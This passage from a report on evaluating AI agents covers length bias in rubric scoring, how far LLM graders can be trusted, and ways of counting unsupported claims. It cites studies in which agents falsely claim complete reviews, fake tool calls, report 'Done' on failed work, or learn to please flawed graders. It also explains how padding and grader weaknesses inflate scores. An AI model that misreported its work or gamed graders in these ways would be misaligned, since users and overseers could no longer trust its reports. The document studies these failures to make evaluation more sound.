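This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, because only the instruction changed. But asking for detail also changes what a model says. It may mention a second diagnosis or explain a calculation, and some of those additions deserve credit. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the slope combines the effects on length and content. So it can't show how much of the gain came from verbosity bias and how much from better coverage.

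Scores on the benchmark rose with answer length even though it gives 0 to any answer that contains a listed safety-critical error. That rule can stop an answer from gaining points through dangerous additions, but it doesn't penalize harmless padding.

The gain can be larger under all-or-nothing grading. Suppose that extra text raises an agent's chance of meeting each criterion from 95% to 97%. If the criteria are independent, its pass rate on a 20-criterion rubric rises from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 54% (0.97²⁰). A reader who saw only the pass rates would think the version with longer answers was far more capable.

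### Subtracting points for length

One response is to deduct points from long answers. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' chats with AI models by Hicks and colleagues (2026), uses this length adjustment:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

Suppose configuration A scores 0.60 with answers of 4,000 characters, and configuration B scores 0.57 with answers of 2,000. A is 2,000 characters over the reference length, so it loses 0.0000294 × 2,000 = 0.059 and drops to 0.541. B loses nothing and now ranks higher. A would have stayed ahead only if its original score had been more than 0.059 above B's.

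Zhao and colleagues adjusted their scores in a similar way, with their own slope and a separate reference length for each kind of scenario. The order of the ten models didn't change on scenarios built from real laboratory reports. On the simpler, standardised scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro (2,181 characters on average) fell from second place to fourth, and Kimi-K3 (933 characters) rose from fourth to second.

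The gaps between models can change even if their order doesn't. On the real laboratory reports, OpenEvidence's lead over Baichuan-M4 shrank from 0.073 to 0.038. A company that switches agents only for a gain of at least 0.05 would switch to OpenEvidence based on the first figure but not the second.

The most basic of several problems with length adjustment is that the slope is estimated from a few models on one benchmark and then applied to other models. In the Med Evidence Bench test, 1,000 extra characters on standardised scenarios added about 0.079 to DeepSeek's score and 0.042 to Qwen's, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Deducting 0.058 from both would correct DeepSeek's score too little and Qwen's too much. A team also can't apply either benchmark's slope to its own agents, because a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter and a spreadsheet has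 no obvious length in characters.

Because the slope includes gains that longer answers deserved, the adjustment also removes credit for useful content. It also penalizes answers that need to be long. For example, a proper review of a contract with twelve disputed clauses might need 6,000 characters, and the HealthBench Professional formula would subtract 0.118 from the score of every competent answer. Separate reference lengths for different kinds of task reduce this problem, but tasks of the same kind can still need very different amounts of text.

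Developers can also shorten answers to raise the length-adjusted score. The MDIA developers cut their system's mean answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Under the HealthBench Professional formula, that cut raises the adjusted score by 0.047 if the unadjusted score stays the same. Clinicians may well want shorter answers, so this is not necessarily gaming. But the adjusted score would rise by the same amount whether the developers had removed repetition or warnings that no criterion mentioned.

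A formula that rewards short answers as well as penalizing long ones can give points to an empty answer. In the version used by Zhao and colleagues, an empty answer to a laboratory-report scenario is 1,730 characters below the reference length, so it gets 0.0000575 × 1,730 = 0.10 unless the grader treats it as a safety-critical omission. By comparison, the weakest real model had an adjusted score of 0.19. Deducting points above the reference length without adding any below it prevents this problem.

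For these reasons, an adjusted score is a poor primary metric. It is more useful for checking whether the conclusion depends on length, which is how Zhao and colleagues use theirs. For this check, a team should estimate the slope on its own work. With 100 tasks, it could run both configurations on 33 of them, once each with concise, ordinary and detailed instructions (198 runs). If the higher-scoring configuration stays ahead under every reasonable slope, length doesn't explain its lead. If the order changes, people need to read the outputs before anyone decides.

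### Remedies for agent trials, in order of usefulness

The most useful remedy is to grade only the deliverable. An agent usually ends a run with a message about what it did, which can be long and flattering. If the grader reads this message along with the files, the agent can earn points for saying that it checked every invoice against the bank statement. In the invoice trial, the grader should see only the spreadsheet and the email to the manager when it scores the finished work, so that a long closing message can't raise the score. The team still has to keep the message, because it may contain unsupported claims.

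This remedy doesn't help when the deliverable is itself a long text, such as a market report. The best protection for those tasks is a length limit in the instructions, such as "Email the finance manager a summary of no more than 150 words." Every configuration then has the same limit, and a program can check it. The limit also requires the agent to select the most important information, which is part of the skill being tested. It is fairer than deducting points for length afterwards, because the agent is given the rule before it writes.

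The word limit has to fit each task. The team can write a reference answer, confirm that it meets every criterion, and set the limit perhaps a quarter above its length. If the limit is too tight, the agent may drop a caveat that the manager needs and score higher for doing so. The limit should also cover attachments, or an agent could meet it by writing a 150-word email and attaching a nine-page appendix. Under all-or-nothing grading, a 151-word summary would fail a 150-word limit, so the rubric should state a small tolerance unless the user's own limit is strict.

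Any rubric should also penalize errors and irrelevant material, but these penalties are less dependable than a limit because the grader has to judge them. Specific penalties work best. A grader can check whether "the email recommends action on an invoice that is not in dispute", but it may have to guess whether "the email is too long". Where the source material allows, a criterion can also rule out additional items, as "and no others" does for the spreadsheet. Rubrics should include a general criterion against false statements too, but a grader can apply it well only if it has the documents needed to check those statements.

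Penalties also need enough weight to matter. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, absence criteria carried 8.6% of the weight, and training on those rubrics did not improve the model's performance on these criteria. No study cited here establishes the right share, but if nine-tenths of the points are for including things, an agent gains little by leaving anything out. A team can quickly check the share in its own rubric by adding up the weights. All-or-nothing grading needs no weights, but the pass rule should then exclude penalties for minor irrelevant text.

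A padding test ranks fourth because it detects the problem but doesn't fix it. It takes little effort, and a team should run it before the trial starts. The team makes a longer copy of each output in a finished set, adding no useful content. The copy might restate the findings, explain what a bank reconciliation is, and add some general caveats. A person then confirms that none of the new text bears on a criterion. Because the substance is the same, any rise in score comes from the grader. If the team instead told the agent to write more, the agent might add useful content, and a higher score could reflect either that content or the grader's preference for length.

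The test also has to allow for ordinary inconsistency in the grader. Suppose the team has 40 outputs with 8 criteria each, or 320 verdicts. When the grader scores the originals a second time, 5 verdicts change from "not met" to "met" and 5 change the other way, so the noise cancels out. When it scores the padded copies, 18 verdicts change to "met" and only 4 to "not met". The net gain is 14 verdicts, or 4.4 percentage points, for text that adds nothing. The team should then revise the grader's instructions or choose another grader, and repeat the test.

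If the padded copies score the same as the originals, the grader has passed, but the rubric still doesn't penalize padding. The team then has to decide whether users would mind, for example by showing the finance manager both versions of a few emails and asking which she would rather receive. If she clearly prefers the short ones, the task needs a length limit or the rubric needs a penalty for irrelevant text. The padded copies should lose points after either change.

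A second set of copies can test the penalties. The text added to these copies contains a wrong figure or a recommendation about an undisputed invoice, so their scores should fall. If they don't, the rubric or the grader is missing the kinds of errors that longer outputs are more likely to contain.

The last remedy is to report length beside the score. This doesn't prevent grading from rewarding longer answers, but it takes little effort and lets readers see whether a higher score comes with more text. If B passed 64% of runs with a median email of 410 words, and A passed 61% with a median of 140, the manager can see that B's small advantage comes with nearly three times as much reading. The reported length should cover only the deliverable, with the closing message counted separately. A configuration that fails early may write very little, which lowers its median, so it also helps to compare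 lengths on the tasks that both configurations passed.

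## How far can an automated grader be trusted?

A rubric score depends on the accuracy of the grader's yes-or-no verdicts, and graders make mistakes. In the invoice trial, a grader might accept an email with the wrong total, or reject a correct one because the total isn't in a table. To find out how often this happens, a team has people judge some of the same criteria and counts how often they disagree with the grader.

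### Comparing the grader with people

People checking the grader need the same criterion and files as the grader, but they should not know its verdict or which configuration did the work. Ideally, two people judge each criterion independently and a third settles any disagreement. A false pass is a criterion that the grader passes but people judge unmet, and a false fail is one that the grader fails but people judge met.

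Koc and colleagues checked GPT-6.1 Sol, the grader in *ShellBench*, this way. Annotators judged 290 criteria without seeing the grader's verdicts. Of these, 278 had a reference label, which was the majority view or, where only one person had judged, that person's view.

| | People: met | People: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| Grader: fail | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

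Agreement is the share of verdicts on which both sides match, here (186 + 64) / 278, or 89.9%. This figure can flatter a grader, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for that. The grader passed 71.2% of these criteria and people passed 72.7%, so unrelated verdicts at those rates would match 59.6% of the time. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the grader covered:

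(0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.75

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same submission. When Koc and colleagues ran a grader repeatedly on 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail. Repeating the grading needs no human labour, but it can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

Another easy check is to have the grader score work whose correct score is already known. Lin gave graders blank exam sheets, which scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers, which scored at least 90% in 285 of 288. A grader that fails this test is useless, but one that passes may still misgrade work that is nearly right, which is the hardest to grade.

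### Accuracy on agents' work

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as graders of agents' work. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human verdicts. Of these, 1,615 are on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 are on coding agents' trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups labelled everything separately and agreed on 90.4% of the criteria (kappa 0.81). The researchers then rechecked every disagreement.

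Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. The coding agents met 698 of their 843 criteria, so a grader that passed everything would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing at random. The table shows some of the balanced accuracy results, averaged over four kinds of criterion in each field.

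| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, the best model is about as accurate as people, and even a small model like Qwen3.5-9B is not far behind. Accuracy varies much more between graders on coding trajectories. The human average there combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group. The comparison also favors people, because the final labels came from their own work.

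Peng and colleagues found two main types of error. In partial satisfaction, the grader accepts evidence that meets only part of a criterion, such as an email that gives two of the three due dates. In requirement expansion, it adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain, such as requiring the total to be in bold. A grader's strictness in one kind of work doesn't predict its strictness in another. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 tended toward expansion, while Gemini and Claude were more likely to overlook a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became lenient and Claude was strict.

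Telling the grader to be strict doesn't help every model. On a fifth of the benchmark, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding trajectories by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking for several verdicts at once can also reduce accuracy. Once a single request contained four or five criteria about a coding trajectory, every model tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the effect was small and sometimes positive, sometimes negative.

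These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer graders may well do better. But Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and criteria that combined several conditions. A company's own rubric will probably contain some of both, so its grader could easily do worse than the table suggests.

### A grader that matched physicians

Zhao and colleagues checked the grader of Med Evidence Bench on 159 laboratory-report scenarios, which gave 1,296 verdicts. The reviewers were three senior physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics, and they saw neither the grader's verdicts nor each other's. The main measure was macro-F1, which guards against a grader doing well only on the more common verdict. For each verdict,

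F1 = 2c / (2c + e),

where c is the number of times the grader and people both gave that verdict, and e is the number of times only one side did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. In the *ShellBench* check, F1 is 0.93 for "met" and 0.82 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.875.

The medical grader reached 0.930 and individual physicians averaged 0.904, so on this material the grader was roughly as close to the physicians as they were to one another. The figures don't show that the grader is better than a physician, because they use different references. Zhao and colleagues compared the grader with the majority vote of all three physicians, but compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements between those two.

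The grader and the individual physicians both did worst on criteria about whether the answer had applied medical evidence correctly to the patient. The grader's kappa was 0.70, and the physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. When experts agree this little, a grader's score on the same criteria has no firm meaning, even if it closely matches the majority view.

Zhao and colleagues would accept the grader if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included the physicians' average. This rule is rather lenient because meeting either condition is enough. Checking fewer verdicts widens the interval, so a team could pass a mediocre grader by collecting less evidence. It would be safer to fix a minimum score and a minimum number of verdicts in advance.

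The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 88.9 on research reports and 77.1 on coding trajectories in RuVerBench. The medical result can't be compared directly with those scores because the settings and the measure were different. But the drop of nearly 12 points within RuVerBench is reason enough not to assume that a grader validated on single answers will also be reliable on long trajectories.

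### Correcting an observed pass rate

A team that knows its grader's errors can correct for them. Suppose a grader with *ShellBench*'s error counts passes 80% of the criteria in a trial. People confirmed 186 of 198 passes (93.9%) and overturned 16 of 80 fails (20%). The estimated true pass rate is therefore

0.939 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.79.

The false passes and false fails nearly cancel out, and 80% becomes about 79%.

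The usual correction for an imperfect medical test would give a different answer. It uses sensitivity, the share of met criteria that the grader passes (186/202, or 92.1%), and specificity, the share of unmet criteria that it fails (64/76, or 84.2%):

(0.80 + 0.842 − 1) / (0.921 + 0.842 − 1) = 0.84

This is wrong because Koc and colleagues drew their sample by verdict, so fails make up 29% of the sample but only 20% of the imagined trial. The confirmation rates are unaffected, since each uses only one kind of verdict. Sensitivity and specificity each combine passes and fails, so they depend on how many of each the researchers chose to check. After reweighting the counts to 80% passes and 20% fails, sensitivity is 94.9% and specificity is 76.7%. With these values, the medical formula also gives 79%.

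The correction assumes that the people were right, that the sample was random within each verdict, and that the trial's grader, criteria and agents resemble those in the check. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. A much weaker agent leaves more criteria unmet, so a larger share of its passes will be false and 93.9% will be too high. The team should therefore sample every configuration in its own trial instead of using rates from someone else's.

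Different kinds of criteria may also need separate corrections. On *ShellBench*'s safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. Across all runs, agents passed 94% of these criteria. At these rates, 1,000 safety verdicts would include 60 fails, of which about 35 are real, and 940 passes, of which about 34 are false. The grader would report 60 failures, which is close to the real total of about 69, but it would miss about half of the real ones. This estimate is rough because the sample contains so few errors, but it is a strong argument for having people check some passes as well as the fails.

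### How errors compound under all-or-nothing grading

A grader's errors add up over a long rubric just as an agent's do. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, 34% of perfect work fails an eight-criterion rubric. The reweighted *ShellBench* counts give this 5% error rate.

False passes offset little of this. The same counts give a false-pass rate of 23%, but a run with one unmet criterion passes only if the grader misses that fault and passes the other seven criteria, which happens 16% of the time (0.23 × 0.95⁷). Suppose configuration A does perfect work in 60% of its runs and B in 50%, and every other run has one fault. The grader would pass 46% of A's runs and 41% of B's. Both scores are too low, and A's lead shrinks from ten points to five even though the grader has no bias toward B.

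A grader's errors are rarely independent. If it consistently misreads one criterion, it may fail every run of that task without affecting the others. Before trusting a pass rate, the team should review the criteria that nearly every run fails, since some of those failures will come from faults in the rubric or the grader. It should also have people judge some complete submissions, because agreement on single criteria, such as the 89.9% in *ShellBench*, doesn't show how accurately the grader judges whole tasks.

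### Recurring false passes

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose model learned to please a rubric grader, also examined the grader's mistakes. They collected 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training passed a criterion and three stronger models all rejected it. Language models then sorted these cases into three groups, shown here with examples from the invoice task:

- Partly met compound criteria (36.0%). The criterion asks for the total and the due dates, and the grader passes an email that has only the total.
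- Inferred content (34.6%). The email never says that an invoice is a duplicate, but the grader concludes from two equal amounts that the agent must have noticed.
- Topical matching (29.4%). The criterion asks for the reason a payment is in dispute, and the grader accepts a general remark about disputed payments.

The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. A better grader therefore makes fewer errors, but of the same kinds. Splitting compound criteria prevents the most common error. Requiring the grader to quote the sentence or cell that meets the criterion may help keep it from crediting content it only inferred, because there will be nothing to quote.

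Training made the weak grader's errors more frequent. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the grader had just begun to pass and measured the share (by rubric weight) that all three stronger models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The true shares could be higher, because a case counted only if all three models rejected it.

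When grading the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the stronger models on 82.9% of verdicts, a rate a team might have accepted. But that check did not measure how well the grader would judge answers shaped by its own mistakes. A team that chose its configuration by rubric score should therefore repeat the human check on that configuration's outputs.

### Graders from the same family, and panels

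A grader may favour work from its own model family. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), cited by Lin, reported that models prefer text they generated themselves. In *ShellBench*, the grader is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 0.6 points, so even slight favouritism could decide first place.

Lin's exam study found no sign that graders favour answers from their own model family. On average, each family's graders scored the two families' answers within 0.012 of full marks of each other. The study had only one model per family and no human marks, so it can't rule out the bias in general. The graders also had an official answer for most questions, which probably matters a great deal. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 means that graders are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. A grader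 has much more room for favouritism when deciding whether a summary is "clear" than when comparing a total with £4,310.

The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a model family that isn't in the trial. If that is impossible, the team can compare how often people overturn the grader's passes for each configuration. Suppose the grader passes both configurations on 80% of criteria, but people overturn 9 of 100 passes for the grader's own family and 3 of 100 for the other. Removing the overturned passes at those rates would lower the pass rates to 72.8% and 77.6%, a gap of nearly five points.

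A panel of graders from several model families is another possible remedy, but the evidence conflicts. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding trajectories, so a majority vote among the three should remove many of those errors. However, they tested only repeated votes by one model. Adding votes helped up to about three to five, after which the grader's consistent mistakes remained.

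The other results are less encouraging. In Lin's study, reliability was 0.923 with two graders and 0.922 with six. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three strong models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. Each model had a macro-F1 score between 0.79 and 0.81. Counting a criterion as failed only when all three rejected it gave about 0.80, the same as GPT-OSS-120B alone. Inconsistent expert labels may have lowered all these scores, and a majority vote might do better than unanimity. Still, a panel looks like a poor substitute for human checks. A second grader from another model family is more useful for finding disputed verdicts that people should review.

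### When human adjudication is worth its cost

Peng and colleagues estimate that labelling RuVerBench took 500 hours of skilled work, or about $24,500 at $49 an hour, which is roughly 12 minutes and $10 per criterion. At this price, checking every verdict in a trial of 500 runs with eight criteria each would cost about $40,000, mostly to confirm verdicts that were already right.

When a run must meet every criterion to pass, human review gives the best value on runs that the automated grader failed on only one criterion, because a single human verdict decides whether each of them passes. If 45 of 200 runs are in this group, reviewing them costs about $450. If reviewers overturn a fifth of the fails, as in *ShellBench*, nine more runs pass and the pass rate rises by 4.5 points. Confirming a pass costs more, about $80 per run, because a person has to check all eight criteria.

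Teams are tempted to review only the fails because that takes less work than reviewing passes too, but corrections can then only raise the pass rate. Doing this for just one configuration could make it look better than the other, even if nobody intended that. Both configurations need the same review, including a random sample of passes, and teams should write this into the plan before the first run.

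Human review is also worth paying for when a configuration's lead is small enough for grader error to explain, or when a failure would be serious. For safety criteria, the team should check every fail and a good number of passes, because many of the fails may be false alarms. If one configuration is far ahead, or code can check the criterion, the money is better spent on more tasks. If qualified people keep disagreeing about a criterion, the team should rewrite it or leave it out of the pass rule, because a third opinion only hides the problem.

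## How are unsupported claims counted?

In the invoice run, the agent wrote that a supplier had confirmed a disputed amount, although it had never contacted the supplier. To count such statements, a team has to find every claim in the agent's output and look for evidence that supports it.

The evidence needed to check a claim depends on what the claim is about. "The supplier allows 30 days for payment" is a claim about the world, so the evidence should be in a source such as a contract or a web page. "I checked all forty invoices" is a claim about the agent's own work, which only the trajectory can confirm. If the agent opened 31 of the forty files, the claim is false even if the spreadsheet is correct.

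An unsupported claim may still be true. The supplier may have confirmed the amount by phone to someone else in the company. But the agent had no way of knowing that, so a manager who pays because of the email is relying on luck. A false claim can also be supported, for instance if the agent copies an error from the bank statement. Checking claims against sources won't catch that error, but checking them against a rubric with the correct figure will.

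### From a text to a list of verdicts

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method for scoring individual claims. Three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and looked for each fact in Wikipedia. A text's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that are supported, and a system's score is the average across its texts. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

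For an agent's output, the procedure has five steps, and each can distort the count.

The checker, which may be a person or a language model, first splits the output into single claims. "Harlow Ltd overcharged us by £310 and has agreed to a credit note" contains two, and the trajectory may support only one. But splitting can remove a condition that a claim depends on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a software plugin that started correctly in a test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The claim "the plugin starts with a mock client" would have been accurate, but shortening it to "the plugin starts" would make it inaccurate. A line of a spreadsheet can count as one claim or as four, so the team should split every configuration's output the same way.

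Next, the checker drops greetings, opinions and trivial statements, which can change the score a lot. Min and colleagues had annotators mark facts that were irrelevant to the person, but kept those facts in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%. The plan should therefore define what to drop, and whoever applies the rule should not know which claims have support.

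The third step is to find evidence for each remaining claim, and that evidence has to concern the same thing as the claim. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested an older version of the software. The agent's own messages are not evidence of what it did, so the harness has to record tool calls and results where the agent can't alter them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

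The checker then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found. The number of claims labelled "not found" depends heavily on how well the checker searched. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, asked six newer models for biographies of the same 183 people and compared the claims with passages that a program had retrieved, mainly from Wikipedia. The passages supported only 6% to 14% of the claims. The program probably often failed to retrieve the right passage, since it seems unlikely that these models write biographies four times worse than the ChatGPT of 2023.

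A checker can also be too literal. One coding agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The file had been absent beforehand and the command had succeeded, but an automatic checker flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues rightly accepted the claim, because the command normally creates that file. The checker's instructions should allow ordinary inferences like this, as well as simple arithmetic. If three invoices add up to £4,310, the total is supported even if no document states it.

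Finally, the team weights each claim by its consequences. Yang and colleagues describe a report in which the file count was wrong but the agent's comparison of two folders was still usable. Another report wrongly placed a fix in a version of the software, which could have led someone to release the software without it. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate the importance of facts on two five-point scales, but separating material claims from minor ones is probably enough for a trial. A claim is material if the reader would act differently on learning that it had no support. The person who decides this should see the claim and the task, but not the verdict or the configuration.

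An automatic checker's instructions can change the count considerably. Yang and colleagues compared two checkers, both using GPT-6 Astra, on 2,356 claims from 409 reports by coding agents. One was told little more than to find unfaithful claims, meaning claims that the records contradict or don't establish. It found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. The other, FaithDetector, compared each claim with the records using a list of common errors. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its flags were correct.

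These percentages imply that the human annotators marked about 484 claims as unfaithful, or 20.5%. FaithDetector flagged about 463 (19.7%) and the simpler checker about 367 (15.6%). A team using the simpler checker would have thought its agents more reliable than they were. FaithDetector's figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the annotations may share some of its errors.

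### Choosing a denominator

A report with three unsupported claims out of 40 has a lower rate (7.5%) than a report with one out of 10 (10%), but it contains three times as many unsupported claims.

An agent can also lower the rate without correcting anything. If it adds 30 safe claims to the shorter report, such as "the bank statement covers March", the rate drops from 10% to 2.5%, but the unsupported claim is still there and is harder to notice.

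Two other measures avoid this problem. The count per task is the average number of unsupported claims in a run. The share of tasks with at least one material unsupported claim shows how often a reader could be seriously misled. The table compares two imaginary configurations that each attempt 100 tasks once.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Unsupported claims | 60 | 120 |
| Rate per claim | 6% | 3% |
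| Count per task | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Tasks with a material unsupported claim | 30% | 12% |

B makes twice as many unsupported claims as A, but most of them are minor or fall in the same few tasks. The last row matters most to the finance manager, because one invented confirmation is enough to cause a wrong payment. But a report with one material unsupported claim adds as much to this share as a report with ten, so the team should give the count per task beside it. The rate per claim is more useful to developers, who want to know how often the agent's individual statements are unsupported.

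The coding reports studied by Yang and colleagues show how much the measures can differ. About 20.5% of the claims were unfaithful, or 1.2 per report, and 162 of 435 reports (37.2%) contained at least one. The unfaithful claims were concentrated in fewer reports than chance would predict. With about six claims in each report, a random spread would have put at least one in about 73% of reports. The 57 reports with three or more contained about 70% of the unfaithful claims, so a developer would learn most by reading those.

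Some evaluations give each run a single grade instead of counting unsupported claims. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, had a model rate from 1 to 5 how well an agent's claims matched its tool results, and the average was 3.7. This takes little work, but the manager can't tell from the grade how many claims she would have to distrust, or which ones.

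### Citation accuracy in research agents

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, so a checker can compare each claim with its cited source. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two useful measures. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible accurate citations that the report includes. In the paper's worked example, four of a report's seven citations are accurate, and ten accurate citations were possible. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Thoroughness is a rather harsh measure, because when three sources support a statement, the report loses credit unless it cites all three.

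In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions drawn from a set of 130. A program extracted each cited claim, fetched the linked page and checked that the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For each of the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of citations judged to support their claims ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checks only that a few links lead to relevant pages could easily trust such a report too much.

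The failures include more than false statements, because a citation also failed if the page didn't mention the fact or the judge's verdict was uncertain. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed fell from 78.6% to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. They think that too many sources overwhelm the models. That may be right, but part of the drop could come from how they match citations to sentences. Their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If reports based on more searching have longer passages between citations, more sentences get checked against a source that was cited only for a later sentence.

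Results from different studies are hard to compare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another evaluation that reported citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. That evaluation used different systems, questions and judging rules, so its figures can't be used to confirm or refute the lower ones. A team should treat published rates as a warning and measure its own agents.

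A claim can also have support that the reader cannot find. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 20 research questions to study three open research systems in which several agents pass information to one another. They distinguish hallucinations, which nothing in the agent's input fully supports, from three citation errors: relying on uncited input, giving no citation, and citing only some of the sources needed. In the system AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent had the information, but the citations were missing or incomplete.

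A trial should count invented facts and missing citations separately because they need different fixes. The sorting is not very precise, though, as the automatic method chose the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences.

### False reports of completed work

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents claim to have done work they skipped. In OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a set of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and reports what it found and how it scoped the review. All the files fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the task is feasible. A program checks the trajectory for lines from each file and leniently counts a file as read if it finds even one line that appears nowhere else. A language model then judges what the agent claimed about its coverage.

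Twelve models made 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent falsely reported a complete review in 52.8% of these runs and didn't mention the unread files in another 27.5%. It admitted that it had not read everything in only 19.6%.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking here too. Claude Sonnet 5 made a false claim in 48% of all its runs and Claude Fable 5 in 39%. Among incomplete runs, the figures were 64.0% and 73.6%, so Fable did worse. Fable's share of all runs was lower because it read all the files more often and so had fewer occasions to make a false claim. A manager deciding which agent to use needs the share of all runs, while a developer studying honesty needs the share of incomplete ones.

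A count of false claims also misses runs in which the agent doesn't disclose that its work is incomplete. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of 100 runs, the lowest rate of any model, but in another 54 it failed to mention that its review was incomplete. To catch such omissions, the task can require the agent to state what it checked and what it left out. The checker then marks a missing statement as an omission and compares any statement with the trajectory.

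These rates don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers made the file sets large and scattered the evidence because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

The reports Yang and colleagues studied come from ordinary software work, but only from developers who had agreed to share their logs from public projects. The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done".

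According to Smyth and colleagues, developers also track unsupported claims in system cards, the safety reports published with their models. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours. They say OpenAI had earlier reduced such claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench.

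A rubric for the deliverable misses most unsupported claims. The grader sees only the spreadsheet and the email, so it never reads the closing message, where agents often describe their work, and can't tell whether the agent opened all forty invoices. A rubric can include criteria on whether references support the claims, as Sharma and colleagues do, but its writer can't predict every false statement an agent might make. Rubrics that mostly check whether content is present can make the problem worse, since Mahmoud and colleagues linked such criteria to longer answers with more claims.

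OverclaimBench shows that such a rubric would miss a false claim of complete review. The researchers planted defects in the files, and runs that made this false claim still reported 42% of them. A rubric that listed only the defects would give full credit for each one found, with no deduction for the false claim. Those runs left 58% of the defects unreported, compared with 32% in runs that read every file. A reader who believed the review was complete would have had no reason to look for the unreported defects.

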